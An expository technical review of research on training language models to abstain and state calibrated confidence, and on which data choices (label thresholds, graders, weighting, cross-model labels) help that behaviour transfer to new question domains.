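# Which properties of training data help abstention and calibrated confidence carry over to new domains

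## What abstention and calibration training is, and what it means for it to transfer

A large language model will usually answer a factual question, whether or not its training data supports an answer. Researchers have tried to change this by training models further in abstention and calibration. Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", because the model lacks the answer or the question can't be answered. Calibration means that the confidence a model states matches the share of its answers that are right, so answers given at 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time.

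Any such training uses a limited set of questions, and users ask different ones. A question is out-of-domain when it differs from the training questions in subject, source, format or the reason for abstaining. The behaviour transfers if the model still shows it on out-of-domain questions, and often it transfers only in part. Several choices in building the training set might help or hurt transfer, and the evidence about them is uneven.

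### Why a model trained to answer everything guesses

The guessing starts in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) showed that this stage leads to false statements even when the text contains none. The paper relates writing statements to an easier task, sorting them into valid and invalid ones. A language model can do this by counting the statements to which it assigns a high probability as valid. The rate at which it writes false statements is at least about twice the rate at which it sorts statements wrongly. Birthdays can't be sorted reliably, because no pattern links a person to a date and each right date has 364 wrong alternatives. In an idealised setting where all facts are as arbitrary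 as birthdays, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since these appear in the text constantly.

That result applies to models straight out of pretraining. Later training stages reduce errors, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, but the usual scoring works against this by rewarding guesses. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got over three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far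 fewer errors because it often abstained.

The same arithmetic applies when the score is a training reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard reward for training models to reason is one for a right answer and zero otherwise, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a confident, correct answer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models trained on human preferences also learn to favor confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, because human raters often prefer them.

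One way to encourage abstention is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and abstaining scores zero, a model should answer only when its chance *p* of being right satisfies *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0, which means *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). For a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. Kalai and colleagues put equivalent rules into the prompt for four leading models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

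### What the training adds, and how

A model with well-calibrated confidence can abstain by rule, declining to answer whenever its confidence falls below a threshold set by how serious an error would be. This rule doesn't suit every abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, notes that it is hard to use low confidence to express that nobody could answer a question. (The survey also counts refusals based on safety and values, which are a separate topic.) It also warns of over-abstention, which means declining questions the model would have answered correctly. Training on examples of "I don't know" improves abstention but can also cause over-abstention.

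In supervised fine-tuning, trainers supply the response they want for each question and adjust the model to make that response more likely. The response may be an answer, "I don't know", or an answer followed by a confidence level such as 70%.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses and a reward steers it toward the better ones. Damani and colleagues had a model give an answer together with a confidence *q*, and used the reward

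*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared part is the Brier score, a measure that comes from weather forecasting. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward works out at *p*² − (*p* − *q*)². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. Remove the first *c* and the incentive to be right goes with it: a certainly wrong answer at zero confidence then earns as much as a certainly right one at full confidence, and is much easier to produce.

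A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states, the internal numbers computed on the way to a response. Training the probe leaves the model unchanged. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded these numbers at the end of each trivia question, before the model had begun to answer. They averaged the numbers separately for the questions the model went on to get right and those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new question's score is the position of its hidden states along that direction. The score can sort questions by how likely the model is to answer them correctly, but it is not a probability.

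### Ranking answers well and being calibrated

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration. One sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>g</sub>/*N*) × |accuracy<sub>g</sub> − confidence<sub>g</sub>|

Here *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of answers in group *g* and *N* the number overall. Lower is better.

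AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Assigning confidence at random gives an expected AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every correct answer above every wrong one gives 1.

Suppose a model answers ten questions with these invented confidences:

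| Confidence | 99% | 97% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 89% | 87% | 85% | 83% | 81% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Pairing each of the five right answers with each of the five wrong ones gives 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 22 of them, so AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88, which is good. The three exceptions come from the right answer at 91%, which ranks below one wrong answer, and the right answer at 87%, which ranks below two. ECE can be calculated by splitting the answers into two groups of five by confidence. The top five average 95% confidence and 80% accuracy, a gap of 15 points. The bottom five average 85% confidence and 20% accuracy, a gap of 65 points. ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.40, which is terrible.

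Subtracting 15 points from each of the top five confidences and 65 from each of the bottom five leaves their order unchanged, so AUROC is still 0.88, but ECE over the same two groups drops to zero. Post-hoc calibration makes this kind of correction after training, using a small graded sample from the new domain. A model that stated 50% every time would also have an ECE of zero here, because its confidence would be accurate on average, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because that confidence wouldn't help distinguish good answers from bad ones.

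The difference affects the score when the model can abstain. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer and a confidence threshold of 75%, the uncorrected model answers all ten questions and scores 5 − 15 = −10. The corrected model answers only the five questions it is most confident about and scores 4 − 3 = 1. Raising the uncorrected model's threshold to 90% would have had the same effect as correcting its confidences, but choosing the right threshold requires graded answers from the domain.

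Real models show the same split. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for correctness alone on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and used the probability it assigned to the words of its answer as a confidence score. That score had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.36. They also trained a model with the Brier term, and its stated confidence had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.69 but a much lower ECE of 0.03.

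A low ECE can be misleading on its own. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the Brier term as its only reward reached an ECE of 0.005 on questions of medium difficulty, but its accuracy was zero. When correctness was the only reward, accuracy on the same questions was 63%, with an ECE of 0.36 and an AUROC of 0.51, so the model's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

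### Four ways a new question can differ

"Out-of-domain" covers several changes, and success under one is weak evidence about another.

The subject may be new, as when training uses trivia and testing uses law. Transfer seems to depend on how far the new subject is from the training subject. The trivia probe built by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ranked answers usefully on questions about cities and birth years but came close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe trained on mathematics was also close to chance on commonsense reasoning questions, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55. Ranking can transfer where calibration does not. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), Steyvers, Belem and Smyth fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini to state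 its confidence on academic, mathematical and trivia questions. Both AUROC and ECE improved on medical and legal questions. On TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 while ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.18.

Changing the format of a question can worsen calibration even when the subject stays the same. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) took multiple-choice exam questions on which their models were well calibrated and replaced the last option with "none of the above". This made calibration much worse. The models had received no confidence training, so the result shows only how sensitive calibration is to format before any training to improve it.

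Training may also need to transfer between ways of asking for confidence. A user might want a number for one answer, or might ask which of two questions the model is more likely to get right. Steyvers and colleagues found that training on one kind of request did not help with the other, even though both could draw on the same internal estimate of certainty. After training on comparisons alone, GPT-4.1-mini's numerical confidence on the three new sets was no better than before, and training on numbers did not improve its comparisons.

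The reason for abstaining may also be new. The model may lack the fact, the question may leave out necessary information, its premise may be false, or nobody may know the answer. Training a model to decline questions about obscure birthdays gives it no direct practice at spotting a false premise. Some of these cases may still be similar, though. *PhantomBench* (2026) uses questions about concepts that do not exist, and models behaved on them much as they did on questions about real but rare concepts. Wen and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether abstention can become a general skill, and current models still abstain poorly on broad tests.

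Published tests usually change several of these things at once. Damani and colleagues' calibrated model had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA and an average of 0.21 on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and commonsense. The higher figure was still about half the original model's error, but we can't tell from the average which change raised it.

### The first transfer experiments

Two studies from 2022 set the pattern for later work. In one, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and graded them. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training set, so the model learned to estimate its probability of being correct. After training on trivia alone, the largest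 model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic. It scored lower on writing Python functions (0.69), GSM8K (0.62) and a story-completion task (0.61).

Calibration carried over less well than ranking. On story completion, the model gave uniformly low probabilities. Even on arithmetic, where its ranking was excellent, its Brier score was 0.19 (lower is better), compared with 0.04 when the training set included arithmetic and every other task except GSM8K. This broader training also raised AUROC on GSM8K to 0.75, but the model was still miscalibrated there, having gone from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

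In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence along with its answer. They used about 10,000 arithmetic questions, mostly addition and subtraction, and labelled each with GPT-3's accuracy on questions of that type. They then tested the model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below a given number.

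On the questions with several answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16 points, against 31 for a baseline that always stated the same confidence. GPT-3 answered these questions correctly far more often than the training questions, but its stated confidence did not rise enough to match. On multiplication and division the gap was 19 points, worse than the baseline's 8.5. The baseline did well there because those questions were only slightly harder than the training ones. Lin and colleagues noted that the content and format of their questions had not shifted much, so even the better result shows transfer only to fairly similar questions.

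Someone building a dataset today has to make several choices that these two studies mostly did not vary. The first is how to decide which questions the model should answer and which it should decline, and whether those labels must come from the model being trained or can come from another model. The second is whether to train toward graded correctness or an internal sign of certainty, such as how often the model's sampled answers agree. The builder then decides how many subjects and datasets to cover, how much to vary formats, prompts and reasons for abstaining, and how much ordinary instruction data (general question-and-response examples that teach a model to follow instructions) to mix in. The last choice is which shifts to test.

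## Labelling questions from the model's own sampled answers

A training set for abstention has to mark which questions the model should answer and which it should decline. This depends on what the particular model can answer, so it can't be judged from the question alone. The usual solution is to test the model on questions with known answers and give each question a correctness label based on the result. In an early example, Kadavath and colleagues graded thirty answers per trivia question. Later work mostly uses ten or fewer.

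### From sampled answers to training examples

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to each question, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. Grade each answer against the known right one.
3. Turn the share of right answers into a target. The simplest rule is a threshold: the model should answer if the share reaches it and decline otherwise.
4. Write the training response. Above the threshold this is often one of the model's own right answers, and below it a fixed sentence such as "I don't know".

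Suppose a model answers each of five questions ten times, with the invented results below. The threshold columns show the training response for each question. The last column shows an alternative, training the model to state the share as its confidence.

| Question | Right answers | Threshold 10% | Threshold 50% | Threshold 100% | Confidence target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | 10 of 10 | answer | answer | answer | answer, 100% |
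| Painter of *The Night Watch* | 9 of 10 | answer | answer | decline | answer, 90% |
| River through Ljubljana | 5 of 10 | answer | answer | decline | answer, 50% |
| Eurovision winner in 1972 | 1 of 10 | answer | decline | decline | answer, 10% |
| Birthday of a minor poet | 0 of 10 | decline | decline | decline | decline |

Raising the threshold from 10% to 100% turns three of the four answers into abstentions, although the model is the same. The choice of threshold implies a judgment about how bad errors are. At 100%, the model learns to decline the *Night Watch* question, which makes sense only if a wrong answer is more than nine times as bad as a right answer is good. Training it to answer the Eurovision question, as the 10% threshold does, makes sense only if errors do almost no harm.

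Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often the model answers a question correctly. If the threshold is 100%, a question that the model gets right 95% of the time will be mislabelled 40% of the time, because at least one of the ten answers will be wrong. If the threshold is 10%, a question that the model gets right only 5% of the time has a 40% chance of passing with at least one correct answer, which trains the model to answer a question it nearly always gets wrong.

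Grading adds errors of its own. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) compared three automatic graders with a human annotator on two question sets. Exact matching, which accepts only answers worded the same as the reference answer, agreed with the human 63% of the time on one set and 71% on the other. A language-model grader agreed 93% to 94% of the time. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, 88% of the questions had no right answer among five samples under exact matching, compared with 67% under the language-model grader. The choice of grader alone would therefore switch about a fifth of the questions between "answer" and "decline".

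### R-Tuning, Alignment for Honesty and the "Idk" datasets

Three papers from late 2023 and early 2024 established the approach. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) graded one answer from the model per question. In their main version, every training response contained the right answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had got the question right and "I am unsure" if it had not. A second version replaced the answers to missed questions with phrases such as "The answer is unknown". They trained models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions in 31 domains, and separately on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They held out about half of the domains in each set for testing.

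The R-Tuning paper scored its main version by average precision, which is high when a model answers well and gives its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. On the held-back domains, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons. On ParaRel, it scored 77 against 64 with a 13-billion-parameter model, but 75 against 78 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Both methods trained on the same questions and right answers, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding "sure" or "unsure". However, average precision mixes accuracy with confidence ranking and doesn't measure abstention.

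The second version shows how the model performs when it actually declines questions. With 13 billion parameters, it answered 44% of ParaRel test questions from the training domains and got 87% of those right. On the new domains it answered 30% and got 76% of those right. The original model could correctly answer only 34% of all the questions there, so the second version was still good at choosing which questions to answer. But the paper's figures imply that it also declined more of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, about 40% in the new domains compared with about 17% in the training domains. On MMLU this over-abstention was high in both the training subjects (about 43%) and the new ones (about 37%).

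Zhang and colleagues also tested the main version on questions with false premises, invented concepts or no known answer, and it declined between 87% and 99% of them, depending on the model and the set. The tests included no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. The high rates alone therefore don't show that abstention transferred to these new reasons for declining. When *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* applied R-Tuning to a 3-billion-parameter model, the model marked all the questions about invented concepts as unknown, along with 94% of the answerable questions in the same set. R-Tuning nevertheless remained a standard method, and *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) chose it for its "broad adoption".

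In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) sampled ten answers to each question and set the threshold at 10%, so their main model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, learned to decline only questions it had missed all ten times. They trained it on 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large general trivia dataset, and compared four ways of writing the responses. The simplest used either an answer or a fixed "I don't know" sentence. Two others added a confidence to each answer, either as a percentage or in words such as "I'm fairly confident". The last made a separate training example from each of the ten samples, keeping the right answers and replacing the wrong ones with "I don't know".

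They then tested the model on three new sets. Non-AmbigQA contains search queries with one clear answer, so it differs from the training set mainly in source. The second contains questions about who wrote scientific papers published in 2023, whose answers the model could not have known. The third contains easy questions that the model had written itself and answered correctly. In the table, questions are "unknown" if neither the original nor the trained model answered them correctly, and "known" if the original model answered them correctly.

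| Training response | Non-AmbigQA, unknown: declined | Non-AmbigQA, known: declined | New papers: declined | Easy questions: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, only a prompt allowing "I don't know" | 20% | 5% | 29% | 2% |
| Answer or "I don't know" | 31% | 10% | 34% | 8% |
| With confidence as a percentage | 47% | 12% | 87% | 5% |
| With confidence in words | 51% | 14% | 80% | 4% |
| One example per sampled answer | 65% | 24% | 86% | 9% |

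Adding a confidence to the target made the model decline far more of the unknown questions, while over-abstention rose only slightly on Non-AmbigQA and fell on the easy questions. The questions, the threshold and the starting model stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of the target's form. It is good evidence that a graded target transfers better than a bare choice between answering and declining, at least for short factual questions. Yang and colleagues did not check whether the stated confidence was calibrated. The results for one example per sampled answer are harder to interpret, because that version also had ten times as many training examples.

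The training transferred poorly to multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, the model trained to state its confidence in words declined under 3% of unknown questions, and the model trained on one example per sampled answer declined about 10%. Adding 284 MMLU questions to the training set raised these figures to 15% and 79%. The second model then also declined 45% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, so the added questions changed how often it abstained much more than they improved its choice of which questions to decline.

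In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) set the threshold at the other extreme, counting a question as known only if all ten samples were right. They labelled about 79,000 TriviaQA questions this way for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and called the result an "Idk" dataset. After supervised fine-tuning, the model declined to answer 84% of the unknown questions in the TriviaQA test set, compared with 54% when a prompt told it to say "I don't know" if it didn't know. On Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, training raised the share from 55% to 72%, so roughly half of the gain carried over to the new source.

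Over-abstention was severe even on TriviaQA, where the trained model declined about 43% of the questions it had originally answered correctly ten times out of ten. That figure excludes questions it had answered correctly nine times, because the test labels used the same ten-out-of-ten threshold and counted declining those questions as correct. The paper's main score, which adds the share of questions answered correctly to the share rightly declined, can also reward over-abstention. On Natural Questions, it rose from 61% with the prompt to 70% after fine-tuning, but a model that declined every question would have scored 75%, because 75% of the questions counted as unknown.

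Cheng and colleagues also combined the labels from all ten possible thresholds with a set in which every response was an abstention. Each training prompt stated how cautious the model should be, so a user could later change the threshold without retraining. This version scored 72% on Natural Questions, the highest of their methods but still below the score for declining every question.

Yang et al. and Cheng et al. each varied only the threshold. A higher threshold made the models decline more unknown questions and more known ones. These experiments isolate the effect of the label rule, but neither paper shows which threshold works best on new question sets.

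### How labels on unfamiliar questions affect other questions

It isn't obvious why labels on TriviaQA questions should affect answers to anything else. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed a mechanism. When a training question concerns something familiar from pretraining, the model can learn to link it to its answer fairly easily. For an unfamiliar question it has little to build on. It can still reduce its training error by learning what responses to unfamiliar questions usually look like. The best it can do without using the content of the question is

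*P*<sub>unf</sub> = the *P* that minimises Σ loss(*P*, target<sub>i</sub>), summed over the unfamiliar training examples

where *P* is one distribution of responses used for all of them. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this distribution when it met unfamiliar questions later. If the unfamiliar examples all have factual answers, the fallback is a plausible guess. If they all have "I don't know", the fallback is to abstain.

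One experiment trained two copies of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on MMLU questions, whose answers are the letters A to D. The training data differed in the answers to unfamiliar questions, which were spread equally across the four letters for the first model and split evenly between B and C for the second. On familiar test questions, both models' predictions favoured the right letter. As the test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions moved toward the distribution of answers in its unfamiliar training questions.

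In an experiment on TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues sampled twelve answers per question and called a question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They trained one model with right answers throughout, one with "I don't know" on the unfamiliar questions, and one with the same number of "I don't know" responses placed at random. As questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers and the second abstained more. The third abstained at about the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Comparing the second and third models gives the cleanest test of whether correctness labels make abstention follow the model's knowledge, because their training differed only in which questions had the "I don't know" responses.

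Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Kang and colleagues gave the model 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when abstaining also scored −3 but abstained when abstaining scored 0. Like a penalty stated in the prompt, the second scheme sets a threshold, because answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

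The mechanism suggests that abstention will carry over to a new subject if unfamiliar questions there produce the same internal signs of unfamiliarity as those in the training set. Kang and colleagues did not test this, since their test questions came from the same sets as the training questions. A control in Yang and colleagues' work is consistent with it. They trained a model on the same 8,000 trivia questions but with right answers in place of "I don't know". Its accuracy on easy questions it had written itself fell from 100% to 88%, while the model trained with "I don't know" scored 96%.

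### Similar questions with opposite labels

Kang and colleagues note that their account describes questions the model knows nothing about, whereas many real questions are partly familiar. A labelling threshold has to split these partly familiar questions into two groups. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) attributes over-abstention in methods that use correctness labels to two conflicts that result from this split.

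The static conflict arises when the model represents two questions similarly but their labels are opposite. In the earlier example, the model named the 1972 Eurovision winner once in ten attempts. Suppose it never named the 1973 winner. With a threshold of 10%, the model is trained to answer the 1972 question and to say "I don't know" to the 1973 question, though the questions themselves give it little basis for treating them differently.

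A model that can't separate such questions will learn to decline each of them some of the time, and can easily end up always declining them. Suppose the response is "I don't know" in 40% of the training examples for a group of similar questions, and the model learns to give that response a probability of 40%. The remaining 60% is split among possible answers. If the right answer to a half-known question gets half of it, its probability is only 30%. A system that always outputs the most likely response will then decline, even though most of the training examples in the group had answers. This happens because abstentions share the same wording, while answers differ from question to question.

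The dynamic conflict arises during training, when the model may become able to answer some questions that it missed earlier. Their labels were set before training, so the model is still trained to decline them. The paper's method, CRaFT, addresses both conflicts. It considers how certain the model's answers are as well as whether they are right. Before choosing the final data, it also uses a rehearsal training run to measure how the model's knowledge is changing. CRaFT outperformed earlier methods on multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Since it changes both the labels and the training procedure, its overall advantage can't be credited to better labels alone.

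Another response is to leave out the middle group. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue that labels near the boundary are especially noisy, because some right answers are lucky guesses and some wrong ones are only formatting failures. They trained a probe on TriviaQA to separate questions the model got right from those it got wrong, then fine-tuned the model on the 25% of questions farthest from the probe's dividing line. The probe also supplied the labels, so the method is partly a form of training on internal confidence signals, which doesn't require a known right answer for each new question.

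The most useful comparison is with fine-tuning on the same probe's labels without the filter. An and colleagues used a score from 0 to 100 that combines how well a model answers the questions it knows with how well it declines the others. With the probe reading the question before the model answered, filtering raised Llama 3 8B's score on three new sources:

- from 62.5 to 64.0 on Natural Questions
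- from 64.5 to 68.3 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions
- from 22.6 to 30.7 on SimpleQA, the hard factual set on which o4-mini guessed so often

On Qwen3 8B the gains were only 0.7 to 2.2 points. Removing doubtful examples seems to help on new sources, but the size of the gain depends on the model.

### Weighting examples by how well the model knows them

A builder can also keep the doubtful examples and give them less influence. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, from April 2026, calls this knowledge-weighted fine-tuning. It samples five answers to each question and multiplies the question's training loss by

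*w* = (*r* + 1)/6

where *r* is the number of right answers. A question the model always gets right has a weight of 1, and one it never gets right has a weight of 1/6.

The weights are graded, but the labels are binary. The training response is the right answer, followed by a special marker meaning "I don't know" only if all five sampled answers are wrong. A question the model answers correctly once in five tries therefore counts as answerable, but has only a third of the influence of one it answers correctly every time.

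The paper trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on general, medical and science questions, and compared the method with R-Tuning on two other datasets, RefuNQ and SelfAware. Both contain answerable and unanswerable questions, so they differ from the training data in the reason for abstaining as well as in the source of the questions.

| Share with the "I don't know" marker | RefuNQ, R-Tuning | RefuNQ, weighted | SelfAware, R-Tuning | SelfAware, weighted |
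|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 73% | 20% | 71% | 17% |
| Answerable questions | 88% | 47% | 87% | 42% |
| Unanswerable questions | 95% | 67% | 78% | 16% |

The weighted model was much less likely to put the marker on a right answer. On RefuNQ it also distinguished unanswerable from answerable questions better, using the marker more often on the unanswerable ones by 20 percentage points, compared with 8 for R-Tuning. On SelfAware both models used the marker more often on answerable questions, and the weighted model did worse, marking 42% of the answerable questions but only 16% of the unanswerable ones. A likely reason is that the training data included only questions with known answers.

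The weighted model reduced over-abstention partly by using the marker less often in general. On test questions from HaluEval, the general-knowledge set used in training, it flagged 56% of its wrong answers, compared with 90% for R-Tuning. On SciQ, also used in training, it flagged only 22%, compared with 74%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse an unflagged error is than an unnecessary warning.

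The comparison with R-Tuning doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the number of samples, the grading and the cutoff also differ. A better test compares the weighted version with the paper's equal-weight version, which uses the same labels, though this comparison covers only the subjects used in training. On HaluEval, R-Tuning put the marker on 50% of right answers, the equal-weight version on 22% and the weighted version on 11%. On MedQA, the figures were 75%, 42% and 22%. Adding the weights roughly halved the rate, but the change from R-Tuning to the equal-weight version lowered it by more percentage points.

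Grading accounts for part of that drop, and here the evidence does extend to new question sets. The paper repeated the whole method with different graders and changed nothing else. With exact matching, the model put the marker on 46% of its right answers on RefuNQ and 42% on SelfAware, compared with 20% and 17% with the language-model grader. Exact matching had labelled many training questions as unknown because the model's correct answers were worded differently, and the resulting over-abstention carried over to questions from other sources.

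## Whether the labels must come from the same model

Labelling by sampling requires grading several answers per question, and this has to be repeated for every new model. Reusing another model's labels would save this work, but most research on abstention assumes it would fail. *KARL* (2026), which trains abstention by reinforcement learning, gives the usual reason: the limits of knowledge vary between models, so each model needs its own labels.

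The idea that labels must come from the same model combines two assumptions. The first is that models differ in which questions they answer correctly, so the right label depends on the model. The second is that a model's hidden states contain information about its correctness that other models lack, such as a sign that it is failing to recall a fact. If only the first is true, another model could learn where the target model fails from its record of right and wrong answers, without access to those hidden states.

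Models differ in which questions they can reliably answer, though the overlap is large. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) compared three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in pairs. Of the TriviaQA questions that at least one model in a pair could reliably answer, both could reliably answer about 80%. On Natural Questions, the figure was about 60%.

### Predicting another model's correctness

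The strongest evidence against models having private information about their own correctness comes from Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They had several models answer MMLU questions at length and used another model to grade the answers against the key. They then fine-tuned language models to predict, with a "yes" or "no", whether a target model's answer was right, and used the probability of "yes" as the confidence. If models have private information, a model should predict its own correctness better than a different model trained on the same record.

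The table shows AUROC for two large models, each predicting both records. The predictor's input was only the question in the first two columns and also included the target model's answer in the last two.

| Predictor | Qwen's record, question only | Llama's record, question only | Qwen's record, with answer | Llama's record, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
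| Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

Qwen judged Llama's answers much better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%. When the models saw only the question, and so had no answer to check, they predicted Llama's correctness almost equally well. Qwen led by 0.006 on that task and by 0.031 when predicting its own correctness, so a model may have a small advantage from private information about itself. Two pairs of smaller models in the paper show the same slight pattern.

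Xiao and colleagues then trained one general predictor, based on Qwen3 8B, on graded answers from eight models. Its average AUROC on MMLU was 0.866, compared with 0.825 for eight predictors each trained on one model's answers, and it did better on all eight models. Average ECE was about 0.025 for both approaches. Some of the gain comes from having eight times as many graded answers. When the predictor trained only on Llama 3.1 8B's answers was trained until it stopped improving, its AUROC rose from 0.857 to 0.894. The general predictor reached 0.912 under the same conditions.

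These comparisons still use the target model's own record for training, so models the general predictor had never seen are a better test of labels from other models. On Phi-3-mini, the general predictor's AUROC was 0.876, against 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers. On Qwen3 32B, the general predictor scored 0.877 and the predictor trained on Qwen3 32B's own answers scored 0.876. ECE was below 0.03 in all four cases. So on MMLU, labels from eight other models worked about as well as the model's own.

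Much of what the general predictor learns seems to apply to any model. Xiao and colleagues trained a version that received only the question and the letter of the chosen answer. Removing the target model's name from its prompt lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847.

Other studies mostly agree. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared a model's own confidence, sampled 20 times per question, with classifiers that read text such as the question and the answer. The classifiers matched or beat the model's own confidence on three of six benchmarks. Two more studies asked models to predict behaviour in general. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside model given the target model's past results predicted the target's behaviour better than the target did, with an average correlation of 0.28 against 0.19. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent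 advantage for models fine-tuned to predict themselves. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations. Explaining an answer is a different task from knowing whether it is right, so this result is only weak evidence about abstention.

### Moving the predictor from MMLU to TriviaQA

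Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the general predictor carries over to new questions. They trained it on MMLU and tested it on TriviaQA, so both the source and the type of question changed. The results below are for answers by Llama 3.1 8B. The untrained baseline is the probability a model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the answer is right.

| Predictor | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.839 | 0.155 |
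| Trained on TriviaQA, one model's record | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| Trained on MMLU, eight models' records | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| The same, with post-hoc calibration | 0.896 | 0.031 |

The ranking transferred almost perfectly, but the calibration did not. The match in AUROC slightly overstates the transfer, because the MMLU predictor was trained on eight models' records and the TriviaQA predictor on one model's. A predictor trained on eight models' TriviaQA records reached 0.905, so changing the dataset lowered AUROC by only about 0.01.

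For the post-hoc calibration, Xiao and colleagues used 5% of the TriviaQA record, or roughly 700 graded answers, to fit a smooth curve from the predictor's confidence to the share of answers that were right. This removed most of the calibration error. It also raised the predictor's accuracy at classifying answers as right or wrong from 82.8% to 84.4%, the same as for the predictor trained on TriviaQA.

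So a builder who can grade a few hundred answers from a new domain may not need a new training set. But the correction can't fix a poor ranking, and it applies only to the domain it was fitted on. A system that receives both legal and medical questions may need a separate curve for each.

Correcting confidence that is already accurate can also make it worse. Xiao and colleagues compared seven correction methods on TriviaQA using predictors that were already well calibrated. The smooth curve lowered average ECE by 0.002, while Platt scaling, which fits a simple S-shaped curve, raised it by 0.013.

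The correction can still be needed when the training data includes the new domain. When the general predictor was trained on both MMLU and TriviaQA, its AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA rose from 0.905 to 0.910, but its ECE worsened from 0.029 to 0.046.

### How agreement between models hides private information

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that tests like these can miss private information because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Another model can then predict the target model's results well just by predicting its own.

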